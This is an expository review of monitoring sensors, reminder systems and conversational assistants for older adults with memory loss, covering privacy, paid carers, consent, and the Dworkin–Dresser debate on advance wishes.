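The clearest example of a restriction comes from the Dutch interviews. A woman with cognitive impairment sometimes forgot that her mother was dead and packed a bag to visit her. Her family could see this on a camera and stop her from leaving, which may well have kept her from getting lost. Her caregiver still worried whenever nobody was watching, so the camera had not brought much peace of mind.

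Families can also use monitoring data to settle an argument about care. One of the six adult children in the follow-up study had a father who refused extra help because he believed he could manage. This caregiver hoped that monitoring would "prove that we are right", but accepted that it might prove the father right instead. The test would be fairer if the family dropped the matter when the data favoured him than if they kept monitoring until he had a bad week.

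Older adults may restrict their own behaviour when they are monitored, without being told to. *Distant Presence* (Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier interviews in which Berridge found older adults watching their own behaviour to avoid unnecessary alerts that would bother their families. They worried about napping or staying in the bathroom "too long". In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, a man with dementia, responding to the idea of a camera that reads emotions, said he would rather go somewhere else.

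Monitoring can also give people more freedom. Some of the mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study thought location tracking would make them more confident about going out. Among 58 studies of wearables in dementia, Peterson and colleagues found that remote monitoring was the feature most often described as desirable. Nineteen studies described it that way, and some of these linked it to greater independence. But a tracker that could let a man with dementia walk to the shops alone could also be used to call him back each time he sets out. A researcher quoted in *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care* liked GPS bracelets because they would give nurses "some control over the patient's mobility".

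Families also restrict relatives who have no sensors. One daughter in Guiyang hesitated to let her mother attend community events because she feared gossip about her mother's memory. To show that monitoring adds to such restrictions, researchers would need to compare how often people go out before and after a system is installed, or with and without one. These studies collected accounts and opinions, so they show that restrictions happen but not how often.

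### Fewer visits

Relatives disagree about whether monitoring would reduce human contact. One Dutch caregiver expected understaffed home-care organisations to use sensors as a reason to visit less, although the caregiver's father was lonely. Another feared that somebody would read the figures and decide that her mother needed less care time. A third hoped that monitoring would leave more time for real conversation, because children would no longer have to ask about meals and medicines.

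Iversen and colleagues found that sensors replace some visits in Swedish care homes. At night, staff could check an alert or a camera instead of entering the room, and some thought this kinder, since an unexpected visitor can frighten a person with dementia. One said that residents could go to the toilet "in peace and quiet". But night checks in care homes are weak evidence of what would happen to visits at home, where the carer may be the only person the older adult talks to that day.

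### Paid carers under monitoring

The Swedish study is mainly about staff. The researchers observed work at three care homes and interviewed 49 care workers and managers at seven facilities. Staff carried phones with two systems. One sent alerts about residents' falls, location and activity. The other listed each worker's tasks and compared their time with residents to a calculated ideal.

Staff liked having the information at hand and not having to remember every medicine. They complained most about the interruptions. One described the constant beeping as "really stressful". In a filmed visit, a resident was telling a care worker about a garden outside her window when the alarm went off. The worker tried to keep looking at her while reaching for the phone, and the resident began telling her story to the researcher behind the camera. Some residents had complained that staff "just sit over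 there with their phones".

The schedule also didn't suit residents with dementia, who wake and want breakfast at different times on different days. A worker who stays with a distressed resident can therefore look inefficient in the data. One worker said that logging in and out took time she could have spent sitting with residents.

Experienced staff learned which alarms to ignore. When one came from a room where nobody lived, a worker switched it off, guessing that a cleaner had triggered it. All the interviewees had worked in dementia care for at least two years, so new staff may cope less well. A daughter who reads an alert in another town lacks that knowledge of the building.

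## What changes when the system talks, reminds and acts?

A care worker can dismiss a false alert, but when software speaks directly to the older adult, nobody filters out its mistakes first. Even if a reminder shares no data with relatives, it still intrudes on decisional privacy.

### How the software picks its moment

The simplest reminder systems follow a fixed rule, such as giving a reminder to take tablets at eight every morning. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that generates text and can hold a conversation. The model keeps no memory of the user between conversations, so the surrounding software sends it background text each time. This can include a profile of the person, summaries of earlier conversations and recent sensor readings. The model generates its reply from that text and its instructions.

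*ProAgent* (2025) extends this to help that nobody has asked for. The software collects sensor data as it needs them, uses a language model to infer whether the person needs something, and can operate other programs to provide it. The hard part is timing. Let p be the chance that the person needs a prompt at a given moment, B the benefit of a prompt they need, and C the cost of one they don't. Speaking is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

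p > C / (B + C).

If a needed prompt has a benefit (B) of 5 and a needless one has a burden (C) of 1, both invented values, the software should speak whenever the chance that a prompt is needed is above about 17%. If it checks ten moments in a day and each has a 20% chance, it speaks ten times, and on average eight of those prompts are needless. Better data could let it speak only at the two moments that matter, so reducing interruptions usually requires recording more.

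*Beyond Reactive Assistance* (2026) proposes an assistant for people with MCI that measures electrical activity in the brain with a wearable sensor and classifies it as resting, learning or trying to remember. The system treats resting as a sign that the person may not need help. It combines the brain signal with descriptions of the surroundings, the time, the location and a log of activities, and gives help through earphones. Fewer pointless interruptions would be a benefit, but the system would also hold a record of when the person was struggling to remember.

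Reminders produce data too. *Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) tested a reminder system, with alerts and summaries for caregivers, in the homes of two people with dementia. The system reassured the caregivers and helped them follow routines, but the meaning of a response depended heavily on the circumstances. An ignored reminder could mean that the person forgot, was in the garden, had already taken the tablet or was tired of being reminded. Lai and Mihailidis therefore argue against treating reminders as neutral sensors of behaviour. The person also loses the option of quietly ignoring a spoken reminder if a relative will see in the next summary that it was missed.

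### Does a fuller profile improve the help?

Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, measured how much a system used the personal data it held. They built ARC, a voice assistant that leads short, structured conversations about mood, memory, exercise, social life and the past. Participants first answered questionnaires about anxiety, depression, everyday memory, illnesses, sleep and social contact, and a language model condensed the answers into a profile. After each session, the software summarized goals and distress and fed parts of that summary into later sessions, so a remark in a mood check-in could affect the next day's conversation about exercise.

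The 80 participants were aged 65 to 80 and completed 473 sessions of about six minutes each over three days. They joined through an online research platform, and 89% had already used a chatbot. Their everyday cognition was relatively well preserved, and they were not a sample of people with MCI.

To check for personalisation, the team compared the meaning of ARC's replies with each participant's background text. The replies were much closer to the participant's text on the session's topic than to the same person's text on other topics, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. They were only 0.08 standard deviations closer to the participant's own text than to other people's text on the same topic. ARC stayed on topic, but most of what it said would have suited other participants too. Participants still tended to agree that it had adapted to their health (3.97 out of 5), abilities (3.91) and preferences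 (3.79).

The comparison may have missed changes in pace or tone, but these people gave their depression and anxiety scores and received conversations that depended little on those scores. That weakens the claim that better help needs more data, although some help clearly does. Viranda and colleagues point out that reminiscence may need details of the person's life, while memory training can follow a more standard procedure. A developer could therefore collect life stories only for reminiscence.

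### Comfort with "the AI"

Viranda and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be sharing seven kinds of data with different recipients. Average comfort was 5.50 when the AI assistant used the data to personalise its help, 5.28 when it passed them to clinicians and 5.05 when it passed them to care partners such as relatives or home aides. Participants were most comfortable sharing demographic details (5.89) and least comfortable sharing voice recordings (4.90) and reminiscences (4.59), which are the data reminiscence sessions most need.

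These ratings are weak evidence that older adults trust an AI more than their own children, because the differences are small and the participants were rating hypothetical data flows. They also rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the AI on the third, when they had spent longer with ARC. The bigger problem is that a flow of information in contextual integrity needs a recipient, and an AI is not a recipient in the way that a daughter is. A company with staff and subcontractors runs a commercial assistant. The participants had learned beforehand that only the research team could access their data, and a card that named a company's employees might have scored lower.

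The five participants in the Privacy Cards study by Cuadra and colleagues were New Yorkers aged 62 to 85 who lived alone and had used an Amazon smart speaker for at least five weeks. They voiced little worry about privacy when asked in general terms. The interviewer then showed them cards that specified who would receive which data and on what condition, and they sorted the combinations into appropriate and inappropriate.

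A single privacy setting from "low" to "high" could not express the five participants' preferences. One 85-year-old woman had said that she didn't care who found out what she was doing, but with the cards in front of her, she objected to her doctor learning even what time she had filled in a health questionnaire. All five would let the doctor see their answers to the questionnaire, but none would let Amazon's employees or contractors see them. Four accepted Amazon having a list of their interests, one of them with reservations, but nobody wanted the doctor to have it. The 85-year-old explained that she might be using a dating site.

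The participants also misunderstood the company they were judging. None of them realized that Amazon employees develop and monitor the speaker, and several knew Amazon only as a parcel delivery company. They were still confused about who could see their data, even though the researchers had openly discussed their usage logs with them in earlier interviews.

The sorting task may have produced some of the objections, since people given a box marked "inappropriate" will probably put something in it. The misunderstandings about Amazon are firmer evidence than those objections. The task was also tiring. One woman said it was "worse than going to school" after considering only a few of the possible data flows. If such choices exhaust people who manage alone, a long menu of privacy settings is unlikely to protect someone with memory loss.

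### Whose instructions should the agent follow?

An assistant that knows about somebody's missed bills and dangerous driving could help them or report them to others. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Chang, Lee and colleagues asked 38 people whom such an agent should work for: 18 healthy older adults, 10 older adults in the early stages of cognitive decline, and 10 caregivers of people in that second group. Participants saw short illustrated scenes. In one, an agent goes with a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it what happened.

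Participants expected the agent to work for the older adult at first and gradually shift to working for the caregivers as decline progressed. Those with children expected it to shift to their children, while those without were more willing to give control to the agent itself, which in practice is software that a company maintains.

In a later study with a similar method, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a caregiver. One storyboard shows Felix, who has wandered off before, walking to the front door while his wife is out shopping. The software locks the door and messages her. In another, a mother tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off, and the software adds that she made two more driving errors that week.

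A 71-year-old woman with memory problems feared that the agent could "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving. This risk would be greatest for people who already hide their difficulties from relatives, as Lee and colleagues found many do. But several participants with memory problems wanted the agent to speak up for them once they no longer could. They thought it could do so without damaging a relationship, because relatives would find it harder to accuse software of selfish motives. One participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend did not want to find another lawyer because she feared her son would stop loving her.

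These two wishes conflict, because an agent that gradually comes to follow the son's instructions cannot defend his mother against him when she most needs it. Having no inheritance to gain does not make the software neutral, since the vendor writes its instructions and an insurer or care agency may be paying for it.

Someone also has to decide when control should pass to the caregiver, which *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* leaves as an open problem. If the software inferred this from household data, people could mistakenly lose control of their own assistant to a relative. In the earlier example of screening for MCI, about four in ten of the people flagged did not have the condition.

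The 2025 study also found that many healthy participants did not want an agent now, but if their cognition declined, they wanted one that already knew their habits well. Some feared that accepting an agent would bring on dementia, just as a fall detector might bring on a fall. Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent could start with ordinary tasks such as paying bills and learn in the background for years before it offers any memory support. This would create long records about many people who never need that support. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, cite a lifetime risk of dementia after 55 of 48% for American women and 35% for men, so more than half would never develop it.

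The healthy and declining groups are also less distinct than they seem. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems on the questionnaire, and only one of the nine people in the declining group had been diagnosed with MCI. The groups differed in how people saw themselves, which may explain why one resisted help and the other welcomed it.

### Safeguards that feel like restrictions

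Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied people who already used conversational software for health questions, memory exercises or company. The team interviewed 31 of the 45 people with cognitive impairment and learned about the other 14 from a doctor or relative. Twenty-two had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The team grouped people by severity, so the mild group may include both MCI and early dementia.

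The team identified five ways in which the software tried to keep people safe.

| What the software did | What people valued | What people objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Gave cautious answers and no diagnosis | Less risk of confident but wrong advice | Referral to a doctor for a simple question |
| Required a relative or doctor to confirm | Somebody accountable for the decision | Needing approval for small choices |
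| Asked questions before giving an answer | A chance to use their memory | Too many steps when they were tired |
| Cut off or redirected long conversations | Less risk of dependence, mainly in doctors' eyes | Losing convenient company |
| Announced recording and other risks | Knowing that a recording existed | Warnings they could not understand |

The objections are mostly about dignity and effort, and hardly about privacy. A 60-year-old man could not change the time of his own reminder because the software required a second person's face scan, and he described its constant questions as suffocating. A 67-year-old man whose software kept referring him to his family said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she could do alone now required many steps and other people's involvement. Each of the five safeguards may be reasonable alone, but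 together they give a user good reason to give up.

Complaints became rarer as impairment worsened. One explanation is that people's needs change. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at such limited information, but it now suited him. Meng and colleagues warn that people may also lose the ability to notice problems or voice complaints, or that caregivers may deal with the frustrating steps for them.

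Another explanation is the study's design. Doctors or relatives spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment, and the team deliberately drew no conclusions about feelings from those accounts, so complaints from this group had little chance of appearing in the results. One caregiver said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told," but her compliance is not evidence that she likes the software.

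### A phone service and a pair of glasses

The UK Dementia Research Institute runs a centre whose staff support people with dementia in homes with sensors. Routine tasks, technical faults, alerts and calls to participants take up more and more of their time. Serban (2026), a protocol published on 1 December, describes an automated conversational service that will handle simple queries and daily communication with these households and analyse people's speech for signs of cognitive decline. Deployment began in late August 2026 and data collection will last at least six months, so there are no results yet.

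Ruth's son could not tell from the sensors whether she had gone outside at 04:05 or only let the cat out, but the service could at least call her the next morning and ask. Someone who lives alone may also welcome regular conversation.

When a man tells the service about a loose sensor, he also gives it a sample of his speech to analyze, and he can't avoid this unless the service lets him turn the analysis off. If the service reminds him of the analysis only once, he may forget, but if it reminds him at every call, he may say less. A 65-year-old man in the study by Meng and colleagues said that after seeing a recording notice, "I don't dare to say everything."

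Serban expects participants to find the service acceptable, and the study will measure adoption, retention and usability. Those figures might show that people like the calls, but not whether they accept the speech analysis. Letting participants choose calls with or without the analysis, and counting how many choose each, would test this directly.

CrossSense smart glasses identify everyday objects, and a voice called Wispy talks the wearer through using them during a task. For *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, Elton (2026) watched Carole Greig, 71, make tea in her South London flat. The voice told her that the kettle had boiled, where to find the milk, and that a biscuit would be "a perfect treat". Greig lives alone and is still very independent, though everyday tasks can disorient her. After about six sessions, she compared the glasses to "having your own carer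 living in".

Greig's enthusiasm is one person's response to a short trial, and she was partly thinking of help she might need later. One advantage of the glasses over passive sensors is that the wearer can take them off, which should end both the help and the recording. Their drawback is that, to recognise a milk carton, they need to capture whatever she is facing, and during a day that could include a bank letter, a visitor or her own reflection in the bathroom mirror. Anyone who kept those images would learn far more about her than from a camera fixed to the kitchen wall.

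### Refusing help and refusing observation

A man may accept a door sensor that texts his daughter and still refuse a voice that tells him to take a coat. Stronger privacy protection would not change his mind, because he objects to being told what to do. Users in the study by Meng and colleagues objected most clearly to nagging and loss of dignity. Another objection is the fear of losing a skill. It is reasonable to worry that people stop practising what a machine does for them, but none of these studies tested whether prompts make memory worse.

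Software can prompt people to remember instead of giving them the answer. When a 72-year-old man in the same study could not find his medicine, the system asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. The man who felt suffocated objected to much the same technique. To tell a useful question from a tiring one, the software would need to detect fatigue, which again requires collecting more data.

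Wrong prompts are more dangerous than false alarms because the person may act on them. If the software fails to detect that someone has taken their morning tablets and reminds them to do so, they may take a second dose. In the timing formula, raising C from 1 to 20 lifts the threshold from 17% to 80%, so the software should speak only when it has strong evidence that the tablets are still in the box. People who are least likely to question an instruction are most at risk.

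A developer's instructions do not remove this risk, because the model may not follow them. In ARC's exercise sessions, about 3% of replies departed from the planned procedure early in the conversation, compared with 38% around two-thirds of the way through. Viranda and colleagues treat these numbers as exploratory because the automatic labelling was less reliable than their other measures. Most of the sessions on other topics also departed from the procedure more often later on. Such a slip matters little in a chat about hobbies, but it could cause a burn when the user is holding a kettle.

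The last problem is that people may mistake the voice for a person, especially if it is patient. Breithaupt and colleagues had a voice agent interview 30 adults with suspected dementia about their symptoms, with relatives or friends present. It waited through up to five seconds of silence, or ten after questions that needed a longer answer, and users appreciated its patience. The developers had instructed the model to play an empathetic expert neurologist. ARC's developers instead told participants that ARC was not a human or a medical professional, and checked that they had understood.

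A 62-year-old woman in the Privacy Cards study knew that she owned a smart speaker and still became attached to it. She decorated it with white stones, wished it good night, and feared that it would stop working if she unplugged it. She relied on it to detect sleepwalking, and said, "I probably trust her more than I trust a lot of people." She was also more comfortable asking it questions than asking her family, because she did not feel judged. That is a benefit for people who feel ashamed of repeating themselves. But the speaker stored her questions, so they were less private than they felt.

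Dementia makes people more likely to mistake a device for a person, and makes the mistake harder to correct. *Beyond Reactive Assistance* proposes a system that speaks in the simulated voice of a familiar family member. That might reassure a woman with MCI who knows how the device works. If her memory gets worse, she may believe that her daughter is speaking, follow advice her daughter never gave, or wait for a visit nobody has planned. European rules require that users know they are talking to a machine, but a notice during installation would do little for someone who forgets it. The woman may seem content with the voice and follow its suggestions while believing that she is accepting help from her daughter.

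## Can a person whose memory is failing consent to monitoring?

A woman who obeys a device's voice because she mistakes it for her daughter's has not agreed to the device. For her agreement to count, she would need to understand what the device does, decide without pressure, and have decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time she makes it. Doctors and lawyers developed these requirements mainly for single events such as operations. A patient who consents to a hip replacement has to keep the facts in mind for one conversation, and the operation is over the same day, whereas a motion sensor keeps monitoring every night for years.

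### How continuous sensing strains consent

Information about a monitor goes out of date when its functions change. Someone who agreed to a fall detector has not agreed to the memory score that a software update adds a year later. The initial explanation also often lacks detail. Berridge and Turner (2024), in *“Let’s Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age*, describe transparent disclosure about the use of home data in medical AI as still "aspirational".

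Understanding is difficult even for people with no impairment, like the smart-speaker owners who did not know who could see their data. In *Supporting the Well-Being of People Living With Dementia and Their Family Carers*, a study of community arts programmes, researchers checked understanding by asking people with dementia to say in their own words what they were agreeing to. For a bed sensor, a good question would be "Who will know if you get up in the night?" *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a systematic review, describes a study in which trying out the research seemed to improve people's capacity to consent, including that of people with dementia, and after which ten participants refused to continue.

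Pressure on an older person to accept monitoring is usually subtler than a threat. A father who depends on his daughter for shopping and lifts may accept her camera because he doesn't want to seem ungrateful. If the only alternative she mentions is a care home, she has given him little choice.

Capacity depends on the decision. A man who can no longer manage his investments may still be able to say whether he wants a camera in his bedroom, so a diagnosis or test score cannot establish whether he can consent. Capacity can also change during the day. A woman may agree to a sensor in the morning and be frightened of it in the evening. Researchers surveyed in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* found fluctuating capacity difficult to manage, both practically and ethically.

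Forgetting is the hardest problem. Under English law, people can be considered capable of making a decision even if they retain the relevant information only briefly. This is sensible, because forgetting something later doesn't mean they never understood it. But a sensor, unlike an operation, continues after the person has forgotten it. Consent to monitoring includes being able to withdraw, and people can't withdraw from something they don't know is happening.

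### The woman who unplugged every sensor

The vibration-sensor study by Lee and colleagues shows that one act can be interpreted in very different ways. The 84-year-old woman in the first home had scored 20 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. Her family already used notes to help her remember things, so the team put sticky notes beside the sensors. Within a week she had unplugged every sensor, and she later could not recall doing so.

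The team then compared its installations by the percentage of "untampered" sensors, meaning those the resident had left alone after a week. The first home scored 0%. In the second, the team installed ten sensors for an 88-year-old woman with a score of 19. Her son chose places for five, and a language model recommended places for the other five. The model gave equal weight to signal quality and predicted user experience, which included the risk that someone with cognitive decline would interfere. The son's five all stayed in place. The only sensor with confirmed interference stood in plain sight on a counter, and the team suggested that future installations might use "a slightly more obscured location".

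Lee and colleagues treated the unplugging as confusion, and they may well have been right. An unfamiliar white box in a socket looks like something left on by mistake. The woman may also have needed the socket for a lamp, or had a lifelong habit of switching things off at night. The paper reports no complaint from her. If confusion was the cause, a less conspicuous box spares her from puzzling over it several times a day.

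But she may also have been refusing. The notes asked her to leave the sensors alone, and she removed every one. She did not remember this afterwards, but she may still have had a reason at the time. The paper records ethics approval but does not describe how either woman agreed to take part, or how the team would have recognised a change of mind.

The "untampered" score cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would reach 100% whether the woman liked the sensors or did not know they existed, so a team that tries to raise it has a reason to hide them. Watching what she does and asking her about it would provide better evidence.

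| What to check | Suggests confusion | Suggests refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What she says with the plug in her hand | "What's this for?" | "I don't want that in here" |
| What else she unplugs | A new night light as well | Only the sensors |
| Which sensors she removes | Those in sockets she uses | Those in the bedroom and bathroom |
| What she does after a fresh explanation | Leaves the sensor until she forgets | Hands it back |
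| How she lived before her illness | Switched everything off at night | Kept her affairs to herself |

A daily visitor could have collected most of this in the same week. The answers might still conflict, and her confusion can itself be a reason to remove a sensor if finding a strange object upsets her each time. When the evidence stays unclear, the decision depends on which mistake is worse. The recordings from her home went to a drive for research, and the system had no user interface, so leaving the sensors unplugged would not have deprived her of any help. Going without sensors could do much more harm in a family whose mother has twice left the gas on.

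### Asking more than once

Process consent means seeking consent repeatedly and paying attention to behaviour as well as words. Jan Dewing, a nursing researcher, set out a widely used version in 2007. *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, an interview study in prisons in England and Wales, applied it in five steps: researchers learned something about the person's life, assessed capacity, asked for initial consent, kept checking during the research, and gave feedback at the end. *Living restricted lives*, a study of pandemic restrictions in English care homes, used an adapted version that also includes finding out how each person usually expresses consent and how they look when well or unwell. This matters because a person may refuse by changing the subject, and a stranger could mistake that for agreement.

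The method can include people who lack the capacity to consent to research. None of the residents with advanced dementia in *The Impact of Implementing a Namaste Care Intervention in UK Care Homes* had this capacity. A relative or someone else who knew each resident well advised on whether the resident might wish to take part, and the researchers looked for agreement or rejection in the resident's own words and behaviour throughout the study.

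People with fairly advanced impairment can also say no. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* (2026), staff on a specialist ward offered patients a virtual reality program, a soft comforting device or a table of light games. The patients averaged 12.3 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, another short cognitive test. They agreed on 182 of 195 occasions, or 93%. They may sometimes have agreed out of politeness, but the 13 refusals show that asking them made a difference.

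Those devices were used in sessions that averaged 24 minutes, so there was a natural moment to ask. A ceiling radar has no sessions, so somebody has to create that moment, for instance by asking during a weekly visit whether the sensor should stay. *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’*, a study of monitoring in long-term dementia care, shows how easily this question can go unasked. The researchers used Dewing's method because staff and relatives advised that most residents lacked capacity, but they used it to ask whether residents would take part in the study. A resident who declined would presumably have kept the monitors.

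Frequent asking also produces refusals from people who are mostly content. If someone agreed each day with the probability seen on that ward, the chance of thirty agreements in a row would be

(182 / 195)³⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so about seven people in eight would refuse at least once a month. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to refuse and that each day is independent, which is surely wrong, but it shows why families need to decide beforehand what a refusal does. If one refusal ended monitoring for good, hardly anybody would keep it. If the daughter asked again after lunch until she got the answer she wanted, nobody could refuse. A reasonable rule would switch the sensor off until the next planned conversation and treat several refusals in a row as a decision.

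Asking for consent repeatedly protects a person's choice, but it can also hurt her. A woman who has forgotten the sensor learns again each week that someone is watching her, and the news may frighten her every time. Her fear is important evidence, though, because it shows that she was calm only while she didn't know about the monitoring.

### Deciding while there is still time

An alternative is to ask early and record the answer. Let's Talk Tech, a web application, takes a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner through location tracking, activity sensors, web cameras and artificial companion robots. It explains what each technology does and its main benefits and risks, prompts the pair to talk, and records whether the person wants it, refuses it, or would accept it on conditions. It also offers alternatives that involve no such device, so a person who refuses the technology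 can still choose another kind of help. The pair get a summary they can change later.

In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to try a self-administered tool for planning technology use. Thirty-three enrolled with a care partner, and 29 pairs finished all four parts without a researcher present. About half found some of it uncomfortable because it meant thinking about decline or being a burden, but all of those said it was worth it. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) found that both partners reported understanding the technologies better afterwards, and care partners felt more prepared to make decisions. Care partners gained more on several measures. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement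 may have come from spending an hour on the subject with someone interested in the answer, rather than from the tool itself.

The tool leaves several problems unsolved. Some participants could not see why they would need such devices, and people from 12 of the 29 pairs asked for more scenarios about the future. Even healthy people are bad at predicting their future feelings, and dementia makes abstract thinking harder. When asked about the tool an average of four days after using it, four to six of the people with dementia, depending on the question, did not remember it well enough to rate it. The written summary will therefore often guide the care partner more than the person whose wishes it records. Since all but one of the pairs were couples, the pilot offers little evidence about adult children and their parents, who disagree sharply about cameras.

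The summaries may soon reach patients' doctors. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 15 pairs that included people with MCI or early dementia used the tool, and 32 clinicians looked at a sample report. Thirty of the clinicians wanted such reports for their own patients, and 25 wanted them in the electronic health record. A doctor could then tell a worried son that his mother had refused cameras. But a "yes" can also stay in the record after a patient is no longer willing, and the product on sale by then may collect far more than the one she pictured.

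Support at the time of the decision can help people decide for themselves for longer. Berridge and colleagues quote a care partner whose husband had moved beyond the early stage. He could still answer the questions, but "it just takes a lot of like rephrasing". Supported decision-making consists of help like this, such as using shorter sentences, letting the person hold the sensor, and choosing a quiet time of day. But whoever rephrases the question can steer the answer. One check is to have someone with no stake in the answer ask the question both ways. A person who says yes to both "Shall we keep it?" and "Shall we take it away?" has not yet decided.

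The same care partner thought her husband would have given better answers earlier. She said he had become more worried about other people judging him, and a camera would make that worse. His new worry could be a symptom or a preference he wants others to respect.

### When earlier and later wishes conflict

Suppose that Ruth, the hypothetical woman with MCI whose night-time log alarmed her son, writes that she wants her sensors to stay, even if she later objects, so that she can go on living at home. Five years later, she has severe dementia. She pulls the sensors off the wall and cries when her son puts them back.

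In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues for following the document. He was writing about matters such as life-prolonging treatment, but his reasoning also applies to monitoring.

1. Adults have a right to make choices that are bad for them. Smokers may smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't, so this right cannot rest on the idea that people know best what is good for them.
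2. The point of the right is to let people shape their lives by their own values. Dworkin calls this the integrity view of autonomy.
3. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do this. Ruth's present resistance is therefore not an exercise of autonomy.
4. Ruth had the ability when she wrote the document, and how she spends her last years is part of the life she was shaping.
5. She did not change her mind while she still had the ability.
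6. She is the same person now as then, so her right to autonomy requires her son to follow the document.

Dworkin defends the fifth step with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If he pleads for blood while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it, because he has changed his decision. If he pleads for it after an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. On this view, a present wish can cancel an earlier decision only if the person is still able to revise that decision.

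In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues against giving earlier wishes this authority. She developed the argument further in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018).

1. A decision made today can affect Ruth's life only from today on.
2. Illness can change people's interests radically, so what made life worth living at 81 may mean little to her at 86.
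3. Competent people can bring their decisions up to date. Ruth has lost that chance, and the document preserves what she wanted five years ago.
4. People predict badly how they will feel. They tend to overestimate how much illness and disability will harm their well-being, and many adapt.
5. Her son should therefore compare how each option affects her now, treat her words and behaviour as evidence of her preferences, and reject options that cause her pain or distress.

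Dresser's argument is stronger than Dworkin's when someone resists a monitor they once agreed to. Dworkin accepts that opposing an agitated person may do more harm than good, and that there can be humane reasons to give way, although he thinks doing so overrides the person's autonomy. He also requires an actual past decision that covers the present circumstances. Ruth's document meets that condition, but a signature on a vendor's terms or a son's belief that his mother would have wanted sensors does not. Dworkin concluded that most people with dementia have made no such decision, so his argument would rarely apply. It also would not apply to most people with MCI, since he gives people with mild dementia a present right to autonomy if their choices are reasonably stable and in character.

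Dworkin's view of a person's interests is more convincing than Dresser's when the person doesn't notice the monitor. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) quotes Dresser's view that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely compromised mental abilities. On that view, a hidden camera in the bathroom does such a patient no harm as long as she is comfortable. Dworkin's later work distinguishes experiential interests, such as comfort, from critical interests, which concern how one's life goes as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he holds that critical interests remain a person's own even after they can no longer understand them. On his view, a woman who guarded her privacy for eighty years would still have an interest in it.

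| Situation | Following Dworkin | Following Dresser |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed in writing and now resists | Keep the monitor, unless her agitation does more harm | Remove it if the distress outweighs the protection |
| She refused in writing and now seems content with it | Remove it | Keep it if it helps her |
| She refused in writing and doesn't know it is there | Remove it | Her privacy alone may be no reason to remove it |
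| She never decided | Decide by her best interests, using her past values as evidence | Decide by her present interests |

Other philosophers take positions between the two. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that a person who can still value something keeps authority over her own care, even if she is too confused to act on her values without help. On her view, if Ruth resists because she still cares about having a room to herself, her son should help her have one. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower bar and would protect a person's ability to control her experience by making choices. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to decide for themselves in the present because doing so gives them a "sense of liberty". Taking a box off the wall is one small way to exercise that liberty.

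Franklin-Hall proposes that a person's old value still matters if they can no longer understand what it was and why they held it, because they have lost the value without revising it. Their present concerns matter too. In his example, Mr Amato used to think privacy was essential to dignity, but he now wanders half-dressed around his care home and doesn't seem to mind having none. Franklin-Hall doesn't prescribe what the staff should do, but on his view Mr Amato's former standards still bear on what is good for him. The same reasoning would count against putting a camera in his room merely because he wouldn't object.

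Franklin-Hall also warns that life-and-death cases distort this debate by presenting stark alternatives. Ruth's son, however, can take the sensors down on Monday, try a single door switch on Friday, and see whether she sleeps better. Her tears are a good reason to stop using the current sensors, but because of her document he also has good reason to keep looking for a form of monitoring she can tolerate.

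### Who may decide in law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a conventional order of standards for making decisions for someone who lacks capacity. The decision-maker follows an advance instruction if there is one. Otherwise they work out what the person would have chosen (substituted judgment), and if that is impossible, they choose what is best for the person.

Substituted judgment is easy to abuse. Dresser discusses a 1980 Massachusetts case about a 78-year-old nursing-home resident on dialysis. The court allowed the treatment to end because his wife and son believed he would have wanted that. There was no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and he had gone along with the dialysis when apparently competent. Dresser objects that such reasoning lets other people's interests influence the decision while presenting them as the patient's. A relative's claim that "Mum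 would have wanted the camera" has the same weakness when the camera would also ease that relative's own worry.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their decision. This test applies to one decision at a time, whereas Dworkin wanted an overall judgment of whether somebody can still direct their life. A woman could therefore fail Dworkin's test and still have the legal right to refuse a bed sensor.

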